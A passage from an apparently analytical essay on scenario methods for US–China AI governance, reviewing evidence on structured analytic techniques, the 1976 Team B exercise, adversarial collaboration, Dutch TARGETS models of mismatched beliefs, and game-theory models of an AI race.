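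The grid for checking and outsiders looks like this.

| | Outsiders write their own rules | Outsiders follow a great power |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking works** | Treaty with an inspecting agency, which the great powers join late | US–China bargain that others accept |
| **Checking fails** | Courts and regulators in the damaged countries bar developers who will not disclose enough | Two rival blocs |

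The table below keeps one sketch from each of the ten grids.

| Pair | Corner kept | Outcome in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and checking | Decisive; works | Limits imposed by force, because China can now see exactly how far behind it is |
| Lead and identity | Not decisive; hardens | Two rival blocs that compete for customers |
| Lead and authority | Decisive; security officials | National control of laboratories, used to race |
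| Lead and outsiders | Decisive; own rules | Open race in training, with foreign limits only on products |
| Checking and identity | Works; hardens | US–China bargain between enemies |
| Checking and authority | Works; security officials | National control that each side inspects |
| Checking and outsiders | Works; own rules | Treaty with an inspecting agency |
| Identity and authority | Softens; nobody | Rules set by firms |
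| Identity and outsiders | Hardens; own rules | Buyers' club (new): the damaged countries buy from either side, but only audited systems |
| Authority and outsiders | Nobody; follow | US-led bloc, as allies copy American product rules |

All six starting outcomes appear, along with a buyers' club that no earlier method produced. The club appears because outsiders have their own axis, whereas most of the earlier accounts left them out. But the variety partly reflects which corners were kept, and a group that kept different ones could lose several of these outcomes.

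The 40 sketches also overlap. Five questions with two answers each have 2⁵ = 32 complete combinations. Each sketch answers only two of the questions, so it covers 2³ = 8 combinations, and each combination falls within ten sketches. If an open race turned up in 15 of the 40 sketches, we could not infer its probability from that count.

### Does scoring hypotheses improve judgement?

CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as highly effective when analysts have a lot of data to absorb, but cites no evidence for this. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the best-known test, in which 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience were randomly assigned to use ACH or not. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. They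 knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as the languages the man spoke, with the percentage of each tribe that fitted each clue. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities and compare them with the analysts' answers.

Mandel and Dhami, with Christopher Karvetski, had already published an analysis of those answers in 2018.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
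|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analysts' ratings of the clues and the clues' real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts with ACH did slightly worse on the first two measures, but with 25 people in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance. They were clearly better at recognising useful clues, but this did not make their answers more accurate. Both groups did poorly. Their average error was 23 points, compared with 33 for random guesses, and the task may have been too hard to reveal a modest benefit from ACH. A much simpler correction helped more. Rescaling each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error across both groups to 13 points.

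The tribes task was artificial because it gave analysts exact percentages and told them to trust the information. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, with a finding such as "likely", and two informants of varying reliability. The cases came in pairs with equally strong evidence but the labels swapped, so a consistent person would give mirrored answers.

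Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did not help on any of the experiment's measures. Participants' answers to mirrored cases differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = .051). The experiment measured the consistency of their judgements, not their accuracy, and the participants were not intelligence analysts.

Participants in the ACH group had said in advance how much they would trust each kind of evidence. Evidence that someone trusted no more than a coin toss should have had no effect on that person's matrix, but participants still counted it in favour of the hypothesis it named, on average about a third as strongly as evidence they considered certain. An author comparing theories could easily make the same mistake by counting the AI incident channel as evidence for liberalism.

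Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested only the layout of the matrix. They gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same information in one of three formats. In one task, anyone who relied only on supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A. It was chosen by 62% of those who used Heuer's layout, which has hypotheses in columns, and 67% of those who read plain text, but only 39% of those who saw the hypotheses in rows, possibly because people find it easier to read along a row and consider all the evidence about one hypothesis before going on to the next. Anyone filling in a matrix of paradigms could easily swap its rows and columns.

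The same researchers also gave such tasks to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two thirds balanced supporting and contradicting evidence, and 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. If other analysts are similar, most don't have the bias that ACH is meant to correct, at least on tasks like these. Scenario authors may be more prone to it, since they often favour one theory and nobody gives them a balanced list of evidence.

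Other results are more favourable. Artner and colleagues cite two controlled experiments from 2000 in which military analysts tested hypotheses in a structured way. Accuracy improved markedly in one and hardly changed in the other. A 2004 experiment found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without a professional background in intelligence. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reviewed a sample of more than 2,000 studies and reported moderate to strong evidence for ACH, although critics say the underlying studies are too weak to support this. The dissertation also found that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for disconfirming evidence, which is consistent with the critics' main complaint that ACH ignores supporting evidence.

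These studies give little reason to expect that ACH will make a scenario author's judgements more accurate. The best reason to use it is the row-by-row comparison, which helped the British analysts see which clues were useful. An author can make that comparison without the scoring.

### What RAND found in finished intelligence

The experiments did not test the other two techniques. Artner and colleagues studied them indirectly, by checking finished intelligence papers for signs that the writers had used a structured technique.

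| Papers reviewed | Number | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4, two of them only in a box or appendix |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 |

Of the 63 papers, 18 used one of these techniques. These papers generally covered a broader range of outcomes. The others often showed deep expertise but tended to assume that current trends would continue.

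This doesn't show that the techniques caused the difference. Nobody assigned them at random, and analysts who already wanted to explore several futures may have been the ones who chose them. All the papers that used techniques dealt mainly with uncertain future developments, where a range of outcomes is natural, whereas some of the others concerned factual questions. The finding is also partly circular, because most of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, which cover several outcomes by definition. The reviewers relied on their own judgement and did not check whether any paper proved accurate. They call the work a pilot study and say it cannot support general conclusions.

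No paper in the sample visibly used ACH, and only one was built around an assumptions check, so the RAND review and the experiments mostly cover different techniques. The evidence for assumptions checks is little more than one well-argued CIA paper and the reviewers' opinion that another paper needed such a check.

Artner and colleagues mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a handbook of structured techniques, reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures rather than to predict one. Researchers who accept this need a way to judge scenarios other than by predictive accuracy. *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique* (2025), a chapter on a related method, argues that evaluating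 scenario quality is important for making foresight evidence-based.

### The case for transparency

Heuer and Pherson also defend structured techniques for reasons other than accuracy. In extracts collected in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), they argue that each technique leaves a record that shows colleagues and managers the basis for a judgement. Analysts told them that one of the most valuable benefits was hearing differences of opinion early. A structured process also makes disagreements less personal, because someone can object to one cell of a matrix without calling its author biased.

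This defence suits scenario work because nobody can yet score a scenario about 2032 for accuracy. A reader of the assumptions table can see that the open race scenario depends on governments failing to learn how to check training runs, and can dispute that assumption without disputing the others.

But the evidence that structured techniques make reasoning more transparent is mixed. Artner and colleagues thought that papers using them generally made their logic clearer. Yet most of the scenario papers in one of their samples didn't explain how the writers had developed the scenarios, and most lacked concrete indicators of which one was becoming more likely. A matrix can also misrepresent how its author reached a conclusion. In the experiment with British analysts, most of those trained in ACH didn't follow the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, so a manager who read only the inconsistency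 totals would have misunderstood their reasoning.

Defenders can also fairly object that the experiments tested people working alone, while many of these techniques are meant for groups. But group work has drawbacks too. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity, while conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. To protect creativity and still benefit from conflict, team members could each work alone to list the assumptions behind "open race", then meet to argue about the ones that only one person listed.

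## What happens when rival teams interpret the same evidence?

In most structured techniques, one group questions its own reasoning. An alternative is to give the same evidence to two groups with different priors and compare their conclusions. The US government tried this in 1976, when it let outside critics, known as Team B, examine the secret evidence behind its official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Its own analysts were Team A.

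### Why the president's advisers wanted a second team

In the 1960s, the National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the joint views of US intelligence agencies, badly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the US delegation to nuclear arms talks, traces the record in a chapter of Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*. The 1964 estimate, for example, predicted 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, but the Soviets had 1,371. The estimators had begun with an assumption about international relations, that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack and little more.

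In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates were still too mild. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. It did, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

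Three outside panels took part. Two were technical, one on the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the other on Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, on Soviet objectives, is the one most people mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states openly that its members came from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates claimed, and no panel had the task of finding out whether there was a good case that they were less ambitious.

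Team A was a loose group of analysts from many agencies who were already drafting that year's estimate, and they disagreed among themselves. The text of the estimate published by the State Department includes rival arguments that Soviet leaders saw decisive superiority as attainable and that they considered the question much more open.

### What Team B made of the evidence

Team B could see all the data available to the official analysts, but it had only twelve weeks, and several members could spare just a day or two a week. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that on 18 August the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. They had not yet heard any of the expert briefings, which they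 planned for September.

In its report, Team B mainly accused the official estimators of mirror-imaging, the habit of expecting foreign leaders to behave as one's own would. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed that the Soviets did too. Team B argued that Soviet leaders sought global dominance, relied on coercion because of their history and political system, and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Of Friedberg's six positions, the official estimates were close to realist optimism, while Team B combined realist pessimism with liberal pessimism about the Soviet regime.

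These priors affected how each side interpreted particular weapons. The CIA thought the Soviets meant their new Backfire bomber for targets in Europe and China. Team B admitted that the small Soviet fleet of refuelling tankers supported this view, but argued that the bomber could reach the United States with refuelling. It added that the US Air Force treated the FB-111 as a strategic bomber even though it had a shorter range than the Backfire. Here Team B inferred Soviet plans from American practice, which is itself mirror-imaging.

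Assessments of Soviet research on detecting submarines show the effect of a prior belief even more clearly. The Soviets were spending heavily on ways to find US missile submarines without sound, yet nobody had seen a working system. According to official estimates, they had little chance of success within ten years. Team B found the absence of a system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

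Bayes' rule does not support that step, because analysts are almost certain to see nothing if there is no system and less likely to see nothing if there is one. If a deployed system had a 70% chance of staying hidden, seeing nothing would multiply the odds of deployment by about 0.7/1 = 0.7. Heavy spending might justify high initial odds, but the lack of sightings should have lowered them.

### What the Senate committee criticised

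The Senate committee considered outside review of the estimates legitimate, and it praised the two technical panels, which had a real exchange of views with the official analysts. Its criticisms mostly concerned the panel on Soviet objectives, and they raise four choices that anyone setting up rival teams has to make.

Members of the advisory board, which already believed the estimates were too low, helped choose the panels. The committee concluded that the membership of the objectives panel had predetermined the outcome. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had misled, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might likewise have used people who had doubted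 the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that didn't exist. Moynihan's argument justifies including a team of hawks, but not making it the only team opposite an official side that had to produce a compromise among many agencies.

**Whether each team must answer the other.** The two sides met formally three times after the first drafts. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face prestigious and articulate opponents, and neither side changed its position much on broad questions. Team B also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. As a result, the two documents often addressed different questions.

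No neutral party judged between the two sides. The board that received the report had wanted the challenge, and the committee declined to say which side was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of opposing arguments without asking which is true. His objection was reasonable, but in 1978 most of the forecasts couldn't yet be checked because their dates were still years away.

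A report that argues for one side is misleading when people read it without the other side's. Early in December 1976, Wolfowitz warned his colleagues that selective leaks could distort and discredit their report. By the end of the month, details had reached the press in what the committee called "garbled and one-sided form". The organisers could have prepared a joint public summary to release if either report leaked.

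### What later became known

In Garthoff's chapter in Haines and Leggett, he concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong.

| Question | Team B in 1976 | What later became known |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | The SS-16 programme would continue, and the Soviets could convert the shorter-range SS-20 | They deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
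| Detecting submarines without sound | Possibly deployed already | No such threat appeared |
| Military spending | The needs of the civilian economy did not restrain it | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

The official analysts made mistakes in the same direction. From 1974 to 1986, every annual estimate exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. This means the advisory board set out to correct the underestimates of the 1960s when the analysts were already starting to overestimate. The CIA minutes show that one participant in a September meeting believed that periods of underestimation and overestimation alternate, but nobody seems to have asked which kind of period 1976 was.

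Good discussion did not guarantee correct answers to technical questions either. The panel on missile accuracy thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate indicated. Garthoff writes in Haines and Leggett that Team B overestimated the accuracy of two of the newest missiles, and that the official estimates did too from 1977 to 1980, after tests went better than expected. But new evidence revealed the mistake within a few years.

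No comparable evidence has settled the dispute about intent. Team B thought Soviet leaders might well expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was urging disarmament. Garthoff finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war, though he accepts that the question may never be fully resolved.

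Team B correctly saw that Soviet doctrine differed from American doctrine, but was probably wrong about what Soviet leaders would do as a result. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review by the intelligence community's staff, criticized Team B for having "asserted, not documented" its alternative view, but upheld much of its charge of mirror-imaging. The reviewers found that Soviet leaders had considered a doctrine like the American one and dropped it in the mid-1960s, and that analysts could have noticed this in Soviet military writings.

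Defenders also point to the exercise's influence. *Intelligence Report of Team B*, published in 2025 by the US think tank NIPP, credits the team with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and argues that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments. Garthoff thinks the direct effect on the estimates was small and attributes most later changes to new evidence. But an official commenting on the staff review wrote, in a memo released by the CIA, that after the exercise nobody could say there was little demand for deeper analysis of Soviet objectives.

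### Assigned and sincere dissent

Management researchers have tested smaller versions of the same idea. In devil's advocacy, one person or group attacks a plan without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, two groups build opposed plans from the same data and then debate them. In the consensus approach, a single group talks until everyone can accept the result.

In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students analyse a company's strategy using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at exposing assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together. Raters judged the quality of the recommendations, so the experiment does not show that dialectical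 inquiry or devil's advocacy improves forecasts.

Dissent may also work better when the dissenter means it. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere minority with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere minority prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the objector was assigned to make it.

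By this standard Team B was well designed, because its members believed what they wrote. But dissent can make other people think harder even when it is wrong, and this seems to be roughly what happened in 1976. Sincere dissenters also have a stake in winning, which makes the choice of judge more important.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

In adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, opponents design a test together before anyone knows the result. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues proposed a stricter version with three main rules.

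1. Each side learns to state the other's case so well that the other side accepts the summary.
2. Both sides agree in advance to limit the excuses they may make for unwelcome results.
3. Each side states how likely it thinks each result is, and how far each result would change its mind.

One example is a dispute over whether experts can forecast politics decades ahead. Suppose sceptics see a 10% chance that a jointly designed study will find a clear advantage for experts, and their opponents see a 50% chance. If the study finds one, the odds that the opponents are right increase fivefold. Independent reviewers then grade each side on how forcefully it explains away unfavourable results and on whether it produces new ideas to test. They give the lowest marks to anyone who backs out of a bet without a testable reason.

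The third rule is not enough without the first, because two people can agree on a number for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who each see an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it does. Both pairs of figures multiply to 18%, so comparing only the final forecasts would miss the disagreement.

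The two sides in 1976 could have settled part of the Backfire dispute this way, for instance by agreeing how many refuelling tankers each side's view implied the Soviets would have by 1980. Soviet intentions would have been harder to test. Tetlock and colleagues also illustrate their rules with imagined exchanges rather than a finished collaboration, so there is little evidence yet that scorecards would make entrenched opponents honour their bets.

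### The test case with two teams

Suppose one team is made up of hawks, who expect China to break any agreement it can't be forced to keep. The other is made up of treaty advocates, who expect governments to accept limits once they can check each other's compliance. Both teams start from the same four drivers and consider the same eight outcomes for 2032, six from the starting list and two that came from the paradigms. A team keeps an outcome if its members can write a causal chain to it that they believe. The results illustrate the method and are not findings.

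| Outcome | Hawks only | Treaty advocates only |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | Kept | Kept, as the price of failing to agree |
| US-led bloc | Kept | Kept, as a first step towards a treaty |
| US–China bargain | Removed: China would cheat | Kept |
| Treaty with an inspecting agency | Removed: inspectors would miss the cheating | Kept |
| Rules set by firms | Removed: governments would not leave security to companies | Kept, as a stopgap |
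| National control of laboratories | Kept | Removed: inspection makes a takeover unnecessary |
| Limits imposed by force | Kept | Removed: an attack would destroy any chance of agreement |
| Two rival blocs | Kept | Removed: the 2028 accident gives both sides a reason to share rules |

Working alone, either team would miss three of the eight outcomes and might not notice. The hawks, for example, would imagine a treaty that China evades, which in practice is an open race, but they might still say they had considered a treaty.

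A better exercise would use both teams, and each would choose its own members so that its dissent is sincere. The teams would need equal time and similar seniority. Before writing anything of its own, each team would summarise the other's theory until the other accepted the summary. Each team would then write chains for all eight outcomes, including those it finds hard to believe, and reply in writing to the other's objections. A chair from neither team would keep any outcome for which at least one chain survived the objections. The teams would publish their reports at the same time.

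The teams would also bet on indicators, such as whether both governments open a site to trial inspections by the end of 2029. Say the hawks give this a 5% chance and the treaty advocates 40%. If it happens, the odds favoring the advocates' theory over the hawks' are multiplied by 0.40/0.05 = 8. If it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63, so this indicator can weaken the advocates' theory much less than it can strengthen it. The hawks should therefore nominate an indicator too, such as whether either government hides or scatters its computing clusters by the same date.

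Together the two teams restore all eight outcomes, but both think mainly about Washington and Beijing, so neither is likely to propose limits set by courts in the countries that the accident damaged. The Senate committee found a similar gap in 1976, when both the official estimate and Team B's report contained little about events that neither superpower controlled. Garthoff thought the exercise had needed a more imaginative "Team C". In the test case, Team C could come from Kenya and Brazil, whose power grids failed in one version of the accident, and it might begin by asking who will pay for the damage.

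## What if leaders act on a theory that does not fit their situation?

Team B argued that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. If they did think so and were wrong, they might have started a war they were bound to lose. Most of the AI scenarios so far leave out mistakes like this. In the realist pessimist's account of the test case, officials fear a rival's lead and the lead really is dangerous, so the same theory describes both their situation and their beliefs about it. In the 1990s, a group of Dutch environmental modellers varied the situation and the beliefs separately.

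### World views and management styles

The group included Jan Rotmans, Marjolein van Asselt and Bert de Vries, and worked at the Dutch National Institute of Public Health and the Environment. Its model, TARGETS, simulates the world's population, energy, water, food and climate from 1900 to 2100. Scientists disagreed about many of the numbers it needed, such as how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The modellers used three consistent sets of guesses instead of one best guess for each number. They based these sets on Cultural Theory, an anthropological account of how people see nature and society.

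Hierarchists think nature can absorb damage up to a limit that experts can find, so they favour regulation. Egalitarians think nature is fragile and want to prevent damage even if the economy grows more slowly. Individualists think nature is robust and people are inventive, so they leave problems to markets and adapt when they have to. Cultural Theory also describes fatalists, who don't think they can change anything, but the modellers left them out.

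Each view contains a belief about how the world works and a preferred way of managing it. Rotmans and de Vries (1997), in *Uncertainties in perspective*, call these the world view and the management style. In the model, the world view sets the disputed numbers and the management style sets the policies. Combining three world views with three management styles gives nine futures. The modellers call a future a utopia when the two match, because the world then behaves as its managers expect, and they call the six mismatches dystopias.

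In a newspaper column about the model, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1997) reported that when individualists run a world as fragile as egalitarians fear, food production plummets, the sea rises by five feet, and life expectancy sinks to 60 years, compared with 66 in 1990. In *Global Change*, the closing chapter of the 1997 book on TARGETS, de Vries, Rotmans and colleagues call this the egalitarian nightmare. In the opposite case, the "individualist regret", cautious egalitarians run a robust world and leave everyone poorer than necessary.

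Some mismatches do little harm. In *Uncertainty in perspective*, van Asselt and Rotmans (1996) simulated individualists who had no population policy because they saw no population problem. When the world worked as one of the other views expected, the population levelled off at around 11 billion, and van Asselt and Rotmans did not consider the lack of a policy risky.

Rotmans and de Vries (1997) thought in *Uncertainty and risk* that the dystopias were more plausible than the utopias, because world views and management styles clash in real politics. However, the simulated managers never notice that their policy is failing. De Vries, Beusen and Janssen (1997) admit in *Energy systems in transition* that nobody would keep an obviously mistaken policy for a whole century.

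### Decision-makers who change their minds

Marco Janssen, who also worked on the project, had already begun to address this problem. *The Battle of Perspectives* (Janssen, 1995) describes a small model of the economy and the climate with 50 simulated decision-makers. The model works in four steps.

1. Each decision-maker starts with a mixture of the three views.
2. Every year, the model averages the policies they prefer and applies the result.
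3. The model compares the warming each decision-maker expected with the warming that occurred. In the main experiments, it ignores any gap of less than 0.5 °C.
4. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, copies the views that predicted well more often than those that predicted badly, and adds a few random changes.

The views differ most in how much warming they expect from a doubling of carbon dioxide: 0.5 °C for individualists, 2.5 °C for hierarchists and 5.5 °C for egalitarians. By the 1990s, the concentration had risen from about 280 to 360 parts per million. In the model, that rise eventually causes ln(360/280)/ln 2 ≈ 0.36 times as much warming as a doubling would. Individualists would therefore expect about 0.2 °C, hierarchists 0.9 °C and egalitarians 2.0 °C, though the oceans delay some of this warming. The gaps between these predictions grow as carbon dioxide accumulates,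 until some views no longer fit the observations.

Learning helped, but when individualists dominated at the start and the climate was fragile, the decision-makers changed their minds too slowly to prevent an economic collapse. Misleading evidence could slow them further. In one run, a temporary cooling effect hid the warming until 2050, and the decision-makers switched to egalitarian policies only after that.

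*A Future of Surprises* (Janssen, 2000) used a later version in which one kind of institution rules until its predictions fail badly. In a fragile world that starts under individualist rule, the switch comes in about 2030 and reduces warming in 2100 by 1 °C compared with no learning. If the rulers ignore some of the evidence, the switch comes 20 years later and the reduction is half as large.

In a robust world, the economy did better over the century if egalitarians ruled at the start than if hierarchists did, even though the hierarchists' view was closer to the truth. The egalitarians' predictions failed sooner, so individualists replaced them sooner. A large mistake can therefore do less harm than a moderate one if people notice it earlier.

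### The test case in nine cells

To apply this design to the test case, we replace the three views of nature with the three paradigms. The four drivers, including the narrow US lead and the 2028 accident, stay the same in every cell. The rows differ in facts about world politics that the drivers leave open.

- Realism fits if a lead of some months allows one country to coerce the other.
- Liberalism fits if another accident would cost both countries more than a lead is worth, and if governments can learn to check each other's training runs.
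- Constructivism fits if what each country wants from AI depends on how the other treats it.

The columns show what leaders in both capitals believe. The results illustrate the method and are not findings.

| Theory that fits | Leaders believe realism | Leaders believe liberalism | Leaders believe constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Open race | Treaty with an inspecting agency, until one side evades it and uses its lead | Joint pledge, until one side sees what a lead is worth |
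| **Liberalism** | Needless race, which both governments would give up if they understood the costs | Treaty with an inspecting agency | Joint pledge that nobody checks, because leaders rely on goodwill |
| **Constructivism** | Two rival blocs, because each side treats the other as an enemy | US–China bargain, in which constant inspection keeps both sides suspicious | Rules set by firms, as engineers in both countries come to share a taboo |

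The matches run diagonally from top left to bottom right. The table adds few outcomes to the list, but it separates two kinds of open race that would look identical in 2032. Better information would not end the race if realism fits, since both governments already understand their situation, but it might if liberalism fits and both governments learned how much another accident would harm them.

The mismatches are also more plausible here than in TARGETS, where a mistaken climate policy has to last a century to produce the worst results. In these scenarios, a mistaken policy only has to last the four years from the accident to 2032. In Janssen's later model, rulers who ignored some of the evidence took 20 years longer to change course.

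The table covers only cases in which both governments hold the same belief. If their beliefs could differ, each row would have nine pairs of beliefs and the table would have 27 cells. The table also gives each government a single belief, although rival officials may bargain over policy without agreeing on a theory.

### Two mistakes as games

Game theory can show the harm a mistaken belief can do. Suppose each government either races or restrains its developers, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The scores below rank the four possible results for one government, with 4 the best.

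| Result for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both show restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It shows restraint alone | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in whether racing alone is better than joint restraint. The prisoner's dilemma represents a situation where realism fits, and the assurance game represents one where liberalism fits. The pairing is loose, since a realist optimist might see many rivalries as assurance games. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, the same scores with one point subtracted from each.

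In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always one point better: 4 rather than 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 rather than 1 if it races. In the assurance game, the better choice depends on the rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. The average scores are:

restraint: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint does at least as well when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/2.

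If the real situation is an assurance game but leaders believe it is a prisoner's dilemma, both governments race and each scores 2 when it could have scored 4. This is the needless race in the table. One mistaken government is enough to cause it. If Washington understands the game but expects Beijing to race, its best reply is to race as well.

The opposite mistake is to see an assurance game when the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If Washington alone makes this mistake and shows restraint while Beijing races, Washington scores 1 instead of 2 and Beijing scores 4. If both governments make it and trust each other, both show restraint and score 3, one point more than with correct beliefs. This mismatch is also harmless, but only until one government realises that it could score 4 by racing.

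Leaders may not know which game they are in. If they give the assurance game a probability *r*, and think the rival is equally likely to show restraint in either game, the average advantage of restraint is

*r*(2*p* − 1) − (1 − *r*) = 2*rp* − 1.

Restraint is then worthwhile only if *r* × *p* is at least one half. Leaders who are 70% confident that they are in an assurance game and 70% confident that their rival will show restraint should still race, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

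These results depend on the scores as well as their order. If a government expected to lose national independence by being the only side to show restraint, it might score that outcome −5 instead of 1. The ranking of outcomes would stay the same, but restraint in the assurance game would be worth choosing only if the rival's chance of restraint was at least 7/8. A realist and a liberal could therefore agree that the situation is an assurance game and still recommend opposite policies.

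Leaders could also look for a policy that works reasonably well under either belief. Van Asselt and Rotmans found that a mixture of family planning and education was promising for anyone who thought population growth had limits, whether hierarchist or egalitarian. In the two games, the equivalent policy is to match whatever the rival does. A government that did this would score 3 or 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 or 2 in the assurance game, but never 1. However, it would need to see quickly what the rival was training, which it cannot do under the third driver.

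### RAND's models of the race

Philip Root's 2026 RAND models begin with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each of these additions makes the competition worse. Only his last addition, shared risks, can make room for cooperation. It moves the models from the realist row of the table above towards the liberal one.

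An earlier RAND model shows where one game turns into the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let *A* be the value of developing AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still has a chance *x* of finishing first, where *x* is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. The benefit of accelerating is then

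*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is greater than *c*. If *g* is less than *c*, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, let *A* = 10, *B* = 5 and *x* = 0.3, so that *g* = 0.2 × 5 = 1. If *c* = 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* = 2, joint restraint is worth 7.5, racing alone 6.5, joint racing 5.5 and restraint alone 4.5. Each value is 3.5 higher than the matching score in the assurance game above. In the model, restraint is worth at least as much as racing when the rival's chance of restraint is at least *g*/*c*, which is again one half when *c* = 2.

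Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same payoffs, and suggest differing perceptions as a subject for future work. One way to add them, based on the design of TARGETS, is to use the value of *c* that governments believe to predict what they do, and the true value to score the result. If *c* is really 2 but both governments think it is 0.5, they race and each get 5.5 instead of 7.5.

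The two RAND papers differ on repeated play. It adds to the instability in Root's models, but Abraham and colleagues find that it can support restraint. In their model, countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives and ends the game. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, countries can expect nine years of returns (0.9/0.1). If the chance is 50%, they can expect only one. Cooperation is easier when countries expect more years of returns, provided that joint restraint yields more each year than joint acceleration and that each country can detect cheating. The second driver, AI that speeds up AI research, probably brings AGI closer and so weakens the incentive to cooperate.

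Other researchers dispute which game applies. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), some earlier writers argued that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, because racing raises the risk of war and loss of control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the leaders of both countries understand their situation perfectly and still race, even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. For example, if finishing first is worth −2 and finishing second −5, each would rather be first.

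The choice of game also changes the advice. *Strategic Preemption* concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In an assurance game, a pause can work without changing any payoff if it convinces each government that the other will show restraint.

### When beliefs change the situation
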